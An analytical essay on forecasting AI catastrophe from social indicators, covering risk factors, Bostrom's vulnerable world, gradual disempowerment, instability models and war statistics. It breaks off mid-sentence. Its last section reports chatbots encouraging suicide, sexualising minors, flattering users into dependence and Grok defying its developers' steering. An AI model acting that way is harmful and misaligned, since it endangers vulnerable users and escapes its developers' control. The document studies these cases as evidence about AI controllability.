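Some events reveal a danger without adding much to it. Ord writes that he held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in very high regard until Covid, when they disappointed him. One hypothesis he has heard is that they had the necessary skills a generation earlier and lost them through decades of disuse. If so, the pandemic exposed a weakness that already existed. A forecaster could reasonably raise her estimate of the danger from a future pandemic, because the organizations that failed are the ones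 that would have to respond. A fall in politeness has a less obvious bearing on how well they would do so.

Anyone who treats a social trend as a cause of catastrophe has to explain how it would lead to deaths on an enormous scale. Several well-known arguments are attempts to do this.

### Moral psychology and technical power

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, argue that humanity has acquired far more power than its moral psychology can handle. In their account, human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people with primitive tools. People learned to feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, to care mostly about the near future and those close to them, and to feel less responsible for outcomes that many others also helped cause. These habits protected small groups but work badly for climate change, where billions of people each contribute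 an imperceptible amount of pollution and most of the victims are far away or not yet born.

This argument links psychology to catastrophe through democratic politics. Voters won't make large sacrifices for strangers and future generations, so politicians who want a second term won't ask them to. The environment then deteriorates and resources become scarce, which makes war more likely in a world with nuclear weapons.

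Savulescu and Persson also consider the reply that large electorates tend to be right. The jury theorem states that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 10,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if shared biases reduce each voter's accuracy to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Neither percentage describes a real election, because the theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they share biases. The calculation still shows that a large electorate does not protect against a prejudice that most of its members hold.

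Savulescu and Persson's argument gives little support to a forecast based on moral decline, because they write that our moral dispositions have remained "virtually unchanged" while technology has transformed the world around us. People had the same dispositions in every past decade without a catastrophe, so the dispositions alone have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Our technological power has changed, and a forecaster can study that directly by looking at weapons and AI systems.

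Savulescu and Persson propose moral enhancement as a remedy, which includes education and possibly drugs or genetic changes that would make people care more about others. In *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*, Andersson (2014) argues that the flaws that make enhancement attractive would also defeat it. Savulescu and Persson admit a similar difficulty, since the people who develop and select the enhancements will need them too. Because Andersson's objection is to the remedy, it doesn't support optimism. If it is correct, the outlook is worse than Savulescu and Persson hoped.

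A better objection to the forecast is that institutions can achieve a good deal without human nature improving first. In 2012 Savulescu and Persson thought democracy was likely to fail on climate change. Ord later judged that emissions were well below the worst of the four standard pathways and heading for somewhere between the lowest two. He says this isn't great news, since many people had hoped for faster cuts. Still, some of the improvement came from the sort of collective action that Savulescu and Persson's argument suggests we shouldn't expect.

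### Risk factors

Ord links social conditions to catastrophe through the idea of a risk factor, a condition that makes catastrophe more likely without being a catastrophe itself. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he explains that one can measure a risk factor by imagining it removed and asking how much lower the total risk would be.

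He applies this test to war between great powers. He puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and guesses that removing any chance of great-power war would cut that by about a tenth, or 1 in 60. That reduction is larger than the entire risk he assigns to asteroids. The risk would fall because states that don't fear war with one another would build fewer weapons and cooperate better against other dangers. For climate change as a risk factor, his very rough guess is between 0.1% and 1%. These estimates cover existential catastrophes of every kind over a century, so a forecast about AI and mass deaths by 2050 can't use them directly.

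How far a trend should move the forecast depends heavily on the size of the risk it multiplies, so a slight increase in a large risk can matter more than a steep increase in a small one. Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes human extinction at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that extreme warming would multiply this pandemic risk by ten. The average risk would then rise by 45%, but only from 0.01% to 0.0145%. If the strain of ordinary climate change on governments raised a 10% risk from AI by just a tenth, to 11%, that would add a whole percentage point.

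Ord warns that the concept of a risk factor is dangerous because almost everything has some bearing on the future. Better education probably lowers the risk, for example, but someone who works on education in general may do very little about the particular dangers. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggests that people may be tempted to conclude that whatever they already wanted to work on is a risk factor. The problem of selective choice arises again here, because a speaker who can pick any bad trend can also invent a plausible route from it to disaster. Koehler's co-host Robert Wiblin suspects that stories in which several things go wrong are persuasive because their details make them vivid, even though each added detail makes a story less probable.

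Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that nobody understands society well enough to cleanly separate risks, which could end humanity directly, from risk factors, which only contribute to that outcome. Real disasters develop when a hazard meets a vulnerable society and the response goes wrong, and one failure can set off others. They would rather ask how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by which plausible pathways.

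They are right that the line is blurred, so a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a social trend merely because its effect would be indirect. But answering their question still requires a plausible pathway and some idea of how much difference it makes. The claim that children are less safe provides neither until someone explains how harm to children would affect whatever is supposed to keep AI under control.

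### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, he proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global output that lasts over a decade.

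The default condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing extremely destructive things. The world has no reliable way of solving global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone in it were decent, the few who weren't would be enough to destroy many cities.

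These weaknesses in policing and global governance are the link between social conditions and catastrophe. Public morals seem to matter less. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. It could be one, ten, or a hundred, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely.

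A simplified example with 1,000 such people gives the same answer. If they are numerous enough to cause devastation, the number required is between 1 and 1,000, a range of three tenfold steps. Halving their number to 500 removes about 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 3, or about 10%. With a million such people, the range is six steps, and halving their number reduces the risk by about 5%.

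The calculation also works in reverse. If moral decline doubled the number of people bent on mass destruction, the risk from such people would rise by only about 5% or 10% of its previous value. A 2% forecast that came entirely from that risk would become 2.1% or 2.2%.

How selfish people are in general has a similarly narrow effect in another of Bostrom's cases, where a technology tempts huge numbers of people to do something that is slightly profitable for each of them but ruinous for everyone. Suppose half the population would do it for a gain of 1% of their income. Making people altruistic enough to hold out until the gain reaches 2% would prevent disaster only if the actual gain were between 1% and 2%. The character of a few powerful actors can matter far more. If only two states have a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, much depends on whether they regard each other as Finland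 and Sweden do. A forecaster who wants to use a moral trend should therefore look for it among the people who control the dangerous technology.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true. Cremer and Kemp object to his discussion of remedies because an authoritarian state could gain control of the extreme surveillance he considers. They also criticise a wider assumption among existential risk researchers that societies can't stop dangerous technologies from arriving. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention banned hostile changes to the weather and seems to have curtailed further research.

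That second criticism directly affects the forecast because the hypothesis applies only if technological development continues. Given one example of successful restraint, a forecaster should estimate the chance of restraint instead of setting it to zero, though the example doesn't show that states would give up something as profitable as AI.

### AI and weakened institutions

The arguments so far concern how already weak institutions would cope with a dangerous technology, but AI could also weaken institutions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI systems much less capable than a human could raise the risk of catastrophe by changing who holds power and by damaging the information people rely on.

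If American and Chinese leaders believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less on other dangers and take fewer precautions with AI. Large technology companies can also resist the governments that are supposed to regulate them. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before they reached an agreement. AI surveillance also gives states more power over their citizens.

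In each case the proposed link is a loss of the ability to coordinate or regulate when a larger danger appears. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis and don't try to estimate the net effect, so their work gives a forecaster routes to investigate but no number to use in a forecast. AI might also help governments detect outbreaks, check treaties or enforce regulations, and anyone who counts only the harmful routes will overestimate the risk.

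*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no war, terrorist or sudden AI takeover. It points out that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

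If AI does most of the work, this dependence disappears. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. The changes reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion. People might at first grow richer while losing their say over what the economy is for. In the worst case, they could eventually lose access to land, energy and other necessities, because AI systems would use them more profitably.

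One objection is that people can have power without being useful. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, but they have savings, pensions and votes, and politicians are careful not to offend them. Perhaps whole populations could live like that. The analogy is imperfect because pensioners live among workers who have a reason to protect pensions, since they expect to retire themselves. A fully automated economy would have no such workers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ownership or redistribution could keep people prosperous for some time, but doubt that people would keep control of the decisions.

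The argument also implies that forecasters should track, rather than general distrust, labour's share of income, where governments get their revenue, and how many decisions people hand over to machines. Those figures could change dramatically even if everyone remained kind and honest. The argument bears more directly on the separate question about a permanent loss of power than on the running example.

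### From weak institutions to a number

Most of these routes pass through institutions, so they fit into one formula. Let S mean that the institutions responsible for controlling AI are weak, and let s be the probability of S. Then:

P(C) = s × P(C|S) + (1 − s) × P(C|not S)

The overall risk is a weighted average, like the chance of a flight delay when it may or may not snow. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 3% if institutions are weak and 1.5% if they are strong. If s, the probability that institutions are weak, is 0.5, the overall risk is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 2.25%. If bad news about society raises s to 0.7, the risk becomes 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 1.5% = 2.55%.

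The forecast has risen by 0.3 percentage points, which is the change in s (0.2) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional risks (1.5 points). Even certainty that institutions are weak would raise it only to 3%.

Even that small change requires fairly strong evidence. Moving s from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the odds of weak institutions from 1 to about 2.3, so the trend must be about 2.3 times as probable when institutions are weak as when they are strong. Yet the forecast of catastrophe moves only as much as it would for direct evidence with a ratio of about 1.14. The effect is so much smaller because catastrophe usually doesn't happen when institutions are weak and sometimes happens when they are strong. If the trend is evidence about public trust, and public trust is only loosely connected to how well institutions work, the effect is smaller still.

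The effect would be large if the forecaster had thought weak institutions unlikely and believed that strong ones removed nearly all the risk of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks there is only a 5% chance that institutions are weak, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if they are weak and 0.8% if they are strong. Her overall forecast is still about 2.3%. If she then learns something that raises the probability of weak institutions from 5% to 50%, her forecast rises to about 15%.

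A slow decline in trust that everyone has known about for decades couldn't do this, since she would have taken it into account when she chose the 5%. A sudden event might, such as the collapse of an agreement she had expected to restrain the most powerful AI developers. The event would have to affect the countries and companies that build the systems, and do so before the deadline. A fall in trust within a country with no AI industry might seriously harm its citizens and hardly change s.

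The risks of 3% and 1.5% are for worlds with weak and strong institutions, and those worlds may also differ in other ways. For example, weak institutions may be more common where great powers are close to war, and war may cause the deaths. The formula would still give the right forecast in that case, but strengthening the institutions might reduce the risk by much less than 1.5 points.

### Counting the same evidence twice

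A forecaster who has found several worrying facts will want to multiply all their likelihood ratios together. This is correct only if each ratio already takes the other facts into account. For two pieces of evidence, T and R, the rule is:

ratio for T and R together = ratio for R × ratio for T once R is known

Suppose general distrust has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when considered alone, weak AI regulation has a ratio of 2, and distrust matters only because it weakens AI regulation. Once the forecaster has examined the regulation directly, distrust has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is therefore 2, which raises a 2% forecast to about 3.9%. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 would give a ratio of 3 and wrongly raise the forecast to about 5.8%.

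The traveller at the airport could make the same mistake. She raised her estimate of a delay because her aircraft hadn't arrived. If she then hears that it left the previous city late, this explains why it hasn't arrived, but she shouldn't raise her estimate again as though it were separate bad news.

In the earlier formula, distrust is indirect evidence about s. When the forecaster can inspect the laws, the regulators' powers and staff, and whether companies obey them, she may be nearly certain about the current value of S, in which case a survey of public trust would barely change her estimate. The survey could still help a little in predicting how regulation will change between 2026 and 2045, because a distrustful public might later refuse to pay for it or ignore it in an emergency. Distrust could also do harm by another route, for example by making war more likely. A forecaster who thinks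 so should name that route and count only the risk that distrust adds through it.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the contributions of risk factors overlap and don't have to add up to the total risk. Suppose the total risk is 2%, and that removing either distrust or great-power war would cut it to 1.5%. If distrust does its damage mainly by causing wars, removing the second factor achieves little once the first is gone, so removing both might cut the risk only to 1.4%, rather than the 1% you would get by adding the two reductions.

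Double counting probably happens most often with the prior. For example, someone might take a 2% forecast from a panel of experts and then raise it because trust in government has fallen. The experts read the same news, so their forecast probably already accounts for the fall, unless the trend is new or there is some reason to think they overlooked it.

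## Where social indicators have been tested as predictors

The likelihood ratios in the calculations so far were guesses, because nobody can compare worlds that had a technological catastrophe with worlds that didn't. Countries provide a better record. Since the 1950s, more than a hundred episodes of civil war, government collapse or mass killing have begun in countries that had been stable. Researchers can look up the social conditions that preceded each episode, and how often the same conditions occurred without one following.

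### The Political Instability Task Force

The most successful attempt came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics with funding from the US Central Intelligence Agency. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to forecast which stable countries would break down two years later. They defined a breakdown as a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, the sudden collapse of a state or a democracy, or a genocide or similar mass killing. They found 141 breakdowns between 1955 and 2003. The period contains about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), and a breakdown began in only 1.9% of them.

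Because breakdowns are rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed the case-control method from medicine. To study a rare cancer, an epidemiologist compares people who developed it with similar people who didn't, and looks for earlier differences. Goldstone and colleagues had usable data on 117 breakdowns, and for each one they randomly picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable. If an African country broke down in 1969, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three stable African countries in the same year. Without this matching, they might have learned little more than that Africa had more crises than Europe. They also drew the stable countries three times, and the results hardly changed.

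The final model used four of the many variables tested. Regime type mattered most. Full autocracies and full democracies were both fairly stable. The most dangerous regimes were partial democracies with factionalism, where competitive elections choose the leader but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of a breakdown were about 37 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal, though the margin of error runs from about 14 to 101. Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries multiplied the odds by 22, and state discrimination against a minority roughly doubled them. The fourth variable was infant mortality; a country at the 75th percentile had nearly seven times the odds of one at the 25th.

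Infant mortality is the variable in the model most closely related to the complaint that children are less safe. But Goldstone and colleagues measure each country's rate relative to the world average for that year, so if infant mortality doubled everywhere, the forecasts wouldn't change. The variable is useful because it separates countries from one another, probably by picking out those that are poor and badly governed.

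Most other social indicators, including literacy, urbanisation, income, media exposure, inequality, inflation and ethnic diversity, were statistically insignificant once the model included the four variables. Similarly, in the earlier example, public distrust stopped mattering once the forecaster had inspected AI regulation directly.

The political scientist James Vreeland has a serious objection to the regime variable. Coders consider low-level political violence when deciding whether a country's politics are factional, so the model might partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of unrest, and the effect of regime type stayed the same. That is a good answer, although this classification still takes judgment.

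### How many alarms were false

In the matched samples, the model correctly classified about 80% of the breakdowns and 82% of the stable cases. The samples were designed so that a quarter of the cases were breakdowns. The model gave about 94 correct alarms and 64 false ones, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. That percentage is lower in the real world, where breakdowns are much rarer.

To find out how the model would have worked in practice, Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who ranks nearly all the world's stable countries each year from 1995 to 2004, using only data from earlier years. An alarm means that a country is in the riskiest fifth. The results were:

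| | Broke down two years later | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The analyst would have caught 18 of the 21 breakdowns, or 86%. But she would have raised 251 alarms to do it, and only about 7% of them would have been right.

The updating rule gives the same answer. An alarm came before 18 of 21 breakdowns and 233 of 1,225 stable outcomes, so its likelihood ratio is:

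(18 ÷ 21) ÷ (233 ÷ 1,225) ≈ 4.5

The base rate in this period was 21 in 1,246, or 1.7%. An alarm multiplies those odds by 4.5, raising the risk to about 7%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.3%. An intelligence agency could find this very useful, because it could watch about 25 countries instead of 125. Some of the countries that set off false alarms also broke down later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries entering the riskiest tenth break down within five years.

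A social indicator of AI catastrophe as good as this one would raise a 2% forecast to about 8%. That is a large increase, but 8% is still far too low to justify saying that AI will "probably" end in catastrophe. Finding this indicator took decades of data on more than a hundred breakdowns.

### Whether the accuracy lasted

The model passed Goldstone and colleagues' test on new data from 1995–2004. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power had varied considerably over time, had peaked in those same years, and was relatively poor in more recent ones. The Arab uprisings, which began in autocracies, may have contributed to this decline, but they don't fully explain it. Two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar problems.

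Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a likelihood ratio carefully measured in one decade may be wrong in the next. This is a serious problem for a forecast that runs to 2050, particularly if AI changes how economies and governments work.

Forecasts based on age structure seem to have held up better. Cincotta (2021) reviewed forecasts of the rise and fall of democracy between 2010 and 2020, which he and a colleague had prepared in 2007 at the US National Intelligence Council. They had used a simple statistical model and the United Nations' population projections. He judged that the forecasts had done surprisingly well overall, but they had overestimated liberalisation in a decade when democracy was largely in retreat. Age structure is easier to project 13 years ahead than public trust or morals, because everyone who would be an adult in 2020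 had already been born in 2007.

### Turchin's forecast of unrest

Trust in government does have a precise role in another well-known forecast. In February 2010, Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to be "a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. Unrest in the large Western countries had been declining for decades, so he wasn't extending a recent trend.

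Turchin relied on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone had proposed long before the Task Force published its model. The theory treats revolutions somewhat like earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and can be measured, while the event that releases it is hard or impossible to predict. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the measure of pressure, which they call the Political Stress Indicator:

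political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

The three components are:

mass mobilisation potential = (1 ÷ relative wage) × urban share of population × share aged 20–29

elite mobilisation potential = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (elite share of population ÷ government jobs per person)

state fiscal distress = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

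Stress rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, when many young people live in cities, when too many ambitious people compete for too few positions, and when a government that people distrust is deep in debt.

The figures for distrust come from the polls that began in 1958. A rise in the distrustful share from 25% to 80% makes political stress 3.2 times as high, even if nothing else changes. The components are not fully independent, because Turchin and Korotayev calculate elite numbers and elite income largely from wages. A long fall in relative wages therefore raises the first component and eventually the second.

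Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast by counting riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018 in an international archive of news events. In the United States and Britain, both increased roughly tenfold from the very low levels before 2010. There were also steep increases in France, Italy and Spain. Most of the American events after 2010 were peaceful, with demonstrations five times as common as riots, whereas riots had been more common in the late 1960s. They finished this analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd. They expected those protests to continue the rise.

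Turchin did better than the many commentators who expected calm. But his forecast is weaker evidence for his theory than it first appears, because he didn't specify in advance what would count as a miss. "Growing instability" could have meant strikes, assassinations, failed governments or riots. Turchin and Korotayev chose riots and demonstrations in the retrospective test, for the sensible reason that events such as revolutions are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

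Unrest was also so low in 2010 that some increase was fairly likely anyway. Suppose the theory implied a 90% chance of an increase, and people who had never heard of it would have put the chance at 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, so someone who thought the theory had a 25% chance of being right should raise that to about 38%. If Turchin had predicted in 2010 that demonstrations would increase tenfold, the same result would have been much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone else would have expected it.

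Other explanations would also fit. Turchin and Korotayev mention a separate 50-year cycle in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. They left it out of the forecast, but it would also have predicted violence around 2020. The simultaneous increase in five countries might be due to similar structural problems in all five, or to a shared shock such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of social media.

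*Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews the wider field of mathematical history to which this work belongs. It argues that one accurate forecast can't validate a research programme, and points out that the model's developers checked this forecast themselves. Of the 35 works it found on structural-demographic theory, 16 apply the theory to a case and only two set out to test it. Most of the applications report that the theory fits, without saying what would have counted as a poor fit.

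Independent checks matter in this field because results depend heavily on how researchers code historical evidence. A 2019 study in *Nature*, from a group that included Turchin, reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. The journal retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had coded them as evidence that such belief was absent. When the critics used only the observed data, the result reversed.

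Even if Turchin's forecast were completely right, he would have predicted only unrest. The archive counts any gathering of 100 people against government policy as a demonstration. By the Task Force's much stricter definition, the United States had no breakdown in that decade.

### The long peace

Some optimists cite *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as a reason not to worry about future catastrophes. In it, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence had declined over both centuries and decades. Homicide rates in western Europe fell at least tenfold after the Middle Ages, and the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War. Pinker credited the decline to stronger states, trade, wider sympathies and better reasoning, among other things. He didn't claim that it was bound to continue, so optimists who cite the book this way are adding that assumption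 themselves.

Turchin and Korotayev think the unrest after 2010 proved him wrong about collective violence within states over that decade. Their test doesn't cover homicide or wars between states, so it doesn't address most of his case. A more serious difficulty is that wars vary enormously in size. Clauset's chapter *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, which started 1.91 years apart on average. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million.

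Under a simplified rule that roughly matches this range, only a third as many wars reach a death toll ten times as high. Of 95 wars with at least 1,000 deaths, about 32 would reach 10,000, 11 would reach 100,000, four would reach a million and one would reach 10 million. Deaths per war rise faster than the number of wars falls, so the larger wars account for more of the deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The long-run average depends mostly on the few largest wars, so a period that happens to contain none of them will look much safer than it was.

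Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this argument against the idea of a long peace in a 2016 paper on the tail risk of violent conflict. They examined wars over the past 2,000 years and allowed for errors in the historical records. They estimated that the true average toll of very large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average, which suggests that people who rely on the records underestimate the danger. They also found no trend in the intervals between the largest wars.

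*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether the relative peace since 1945 has lasted long enough to show that the pattern of wars has changed. It compares this period with what would be expected if wars kept starting at the same rate, with sizes drawn from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Long quiet periods are fairly common under those assumptions. Clauset estimates that the peace would have to last at least another 100 years to become statistically unusual, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*. He gives a range of 100 to 140 years in an interview with Nautilus, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*.

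An example with made-up rates shows why it takes so long. If giant wars start at random once every 50 years on average, the chance of none in t years is:

e^(−t ÷ 50)

If the rate of such wars has not changed, the chance of 80 years without one is about 20%. If the world has become safer and they now come once a century, the chance is about 45%. The quiet period is therefore about 2.2 times as probable if the world has become safer, which is some evidence that it has, but not much. After another 100 quiet years, the chances would be about 3% and 17%, a ratio of 6.

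Clauset's result therefore doesn't show that Pinker is wrong. A test like this could easily miss a real halving of the danger for a century. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might detect a change sooner. He also counts battle deaths in absolute numbers, whereas Pinker usually divides deaths by population, which makes the decline look steeper.

Later researchers have disagreed about much the same data. Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate to an enormous size. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths instead of only its extreme tail, and found evidence that wars became less deadly around the middle of the twentieth century. Since then, Russia has invaded Ukraine, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted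 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Most of those conflicts were small, so the count is weak evidence about the risk of a giant war.

A forecast about the death of a tenth of humanity depends on the most extreme events, where the evidence of improvement is weakest. Nuclear weapons may have made great-power wars both rarer and far deadlier, and if so, a count of past wars would reflect only the drop in frequency.

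### A forecast of collapse by 2033

A six-part series of online essays from 2022 puts the chance that Western civilisation collapses at 31% by 2033 and 92% by 2070. Both figures assume that nobody fixes the AI systems already in use, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. The series argues that these systems destroy social cohesion and that empires fall when they lose it. The signs of decline it lists include Americans having fewer friends, having less sex and using more mental health treatment. It also cites a theory that empires last about 250 years, an age the United States reached in 2026.

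The series deserves credit for naming deadlines and for defining collapse, mainly as hyperinflation, civil war or a fall in life expectancy below 65. But the opening essay, which gives the probabilities, shows no calculation leading from the signs to 31%. Its historical evidence comes mostly from countries that collapsed or suffered hyperinflation, such as revolutionary France and Germany in 1923. To learn anything from loneliness or distrust, one would also need what the Task Force calls controls, which here would be countries where people were just as lonely or distrustful but which did not collapse or suffer hyperinflation.

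By October 2026 neither deadline had passed, and the United States had not had hyperinflation or a civil war. American inflation fell from about 9% in mid-2022 to about 3% a year later. Life expectancy rose from 76.1 years in 2021, the figure given in the series, to 78.4 in 2023. The series also forecast that US debt would reach a dangerous 90% of GDP in 2026, but debt was already above that level by either of the usual measures when the essays appeared.

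These four years count only slightly against the forecast. A 31% risk over 11 years is about 3.3% a year, so someone who accepted the forecast should have put the chance of four years without a collapse at about 87%. Someone who thought collapse almost impossible would have put it at nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.87, which hardly changes anyone's odds. Reaching 2033 without a collapse wouldn't settle the matter either, because the forecast gives that a 69% chance. Only passing the 2070 deadline without a collapse could count strongly against the forecast, and even then a defender could say that somebody had fixed the algorithms in time.

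### When a social indicator can predict

Goldstone and colleagues had 117 past breakdowns to learn from and three times as many stable cases for comparison. People forecasting a global technological catastrophe have neither, because no catastrophe of the kind in the running example has ever happened and there are no similar worlds that stayed safe to compare ours with. They can borrow a reference class from other kinds of event, but they then have to defend the comparison.

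The outcome was also near in time and clearly defined. When Goldstone and colleagues looked four years ahead instead of two, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 75%. The running example has a reasonably clear definition, but its deadline is 24 years away. Nobody knows how quickly a social indicator would lose its predictive value over that time, although the results of Bowlsby and colleagues suggest that it could do so within a decade.

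Fixing an indicator in advance is much easier, since a forecaster can choose one today and write it down. Forecasters can't test it on new data about the catastrophe itself, but they may be able to test it on a step toward one. Suppose the claim is that distrustful societies fail to control AI. A researcher could rank 50 countries by public trust, forecast which of them will pass and enforce AI safety laws within two years, and then check. If trust didn't predict the result, the argument would lose one of its main supports. If it predicted well, the researcher could measure a likelihood ratio for that step, but would still need separate evidence that the laws prevent catastrophes.

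## What chatbot harm to children shows about controlling AI

Cases of chatbots harming children are evidence about one step toward catastrophe, an AI company's failure to make its system behave as intended. Miller bases his argument on such cases. He writes that since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations have given companies every incentive to stop their products from harming users. They hired many researchers and made public commitments, yet chatbots still encouraged suicide, formed sexual relationships with children and set off psychotic episodes. Miller concludes that negligence alone does not explain these failures. In his view, making an AI system reliably do what its developers want is an unsolved scientific problem, so he sees little hope of controlling a system more capable than any human.

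Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) makes a similar argument about images. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced millions of sexualised edits of people's photos, including photos of minors. The article argues that AI companies have strong motives to prevent such incidents. It questions whether developers could control a system smarter than people if xAI couldn't reliably stop this one, even after a public backlash forced it to try. It also mentions evidence that xAI tried to make Grok reflect Musk's opinions and that Grok often did the opposite. This second example is more telling because there is little reason to doubt that xAI wanted to succeed.

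Both arguments rely on how developers make these systems. Developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing a chatbot's behaviour line by line, and they may discover what it does in an unusual situation only after the public has started using it.

This argument is much better than "children are less safe these days" because it relies on a product doing what its maker had tried to prevent. The recent fall in American teenage depression is not evidence of whether OpenAI can control ChatGPT, and the argument would work even if every victim had been an adult.

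### The cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long and intimate relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it lacked proper safeguards and that the app did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm. Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), so the allegations were not tested in court.

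In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

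Many more lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. As far as public reports show, no court had decided by then whether a chatbot caused a child's death.

We can't tell from the number of suicides among users whether chatbots make suicide more likely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them, or helped most of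 them.

However, Miller only needs to show that chatbots gave responses their developers had trained them not to give, not that a chatbot caused any particular death. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations.

### Why the safeguards failed

Miller mainly blames the difficulty of training, while the people suing OpenAI mostly blame the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was working as designed when it validated what their son told it, and the eight states accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on the product. If the plaintiffs are right, their cases are weak evidence about whether developers can control AI, because the system did what the company built it to do. The companies may instead have wanted safe products but not tried very hard to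 make them.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

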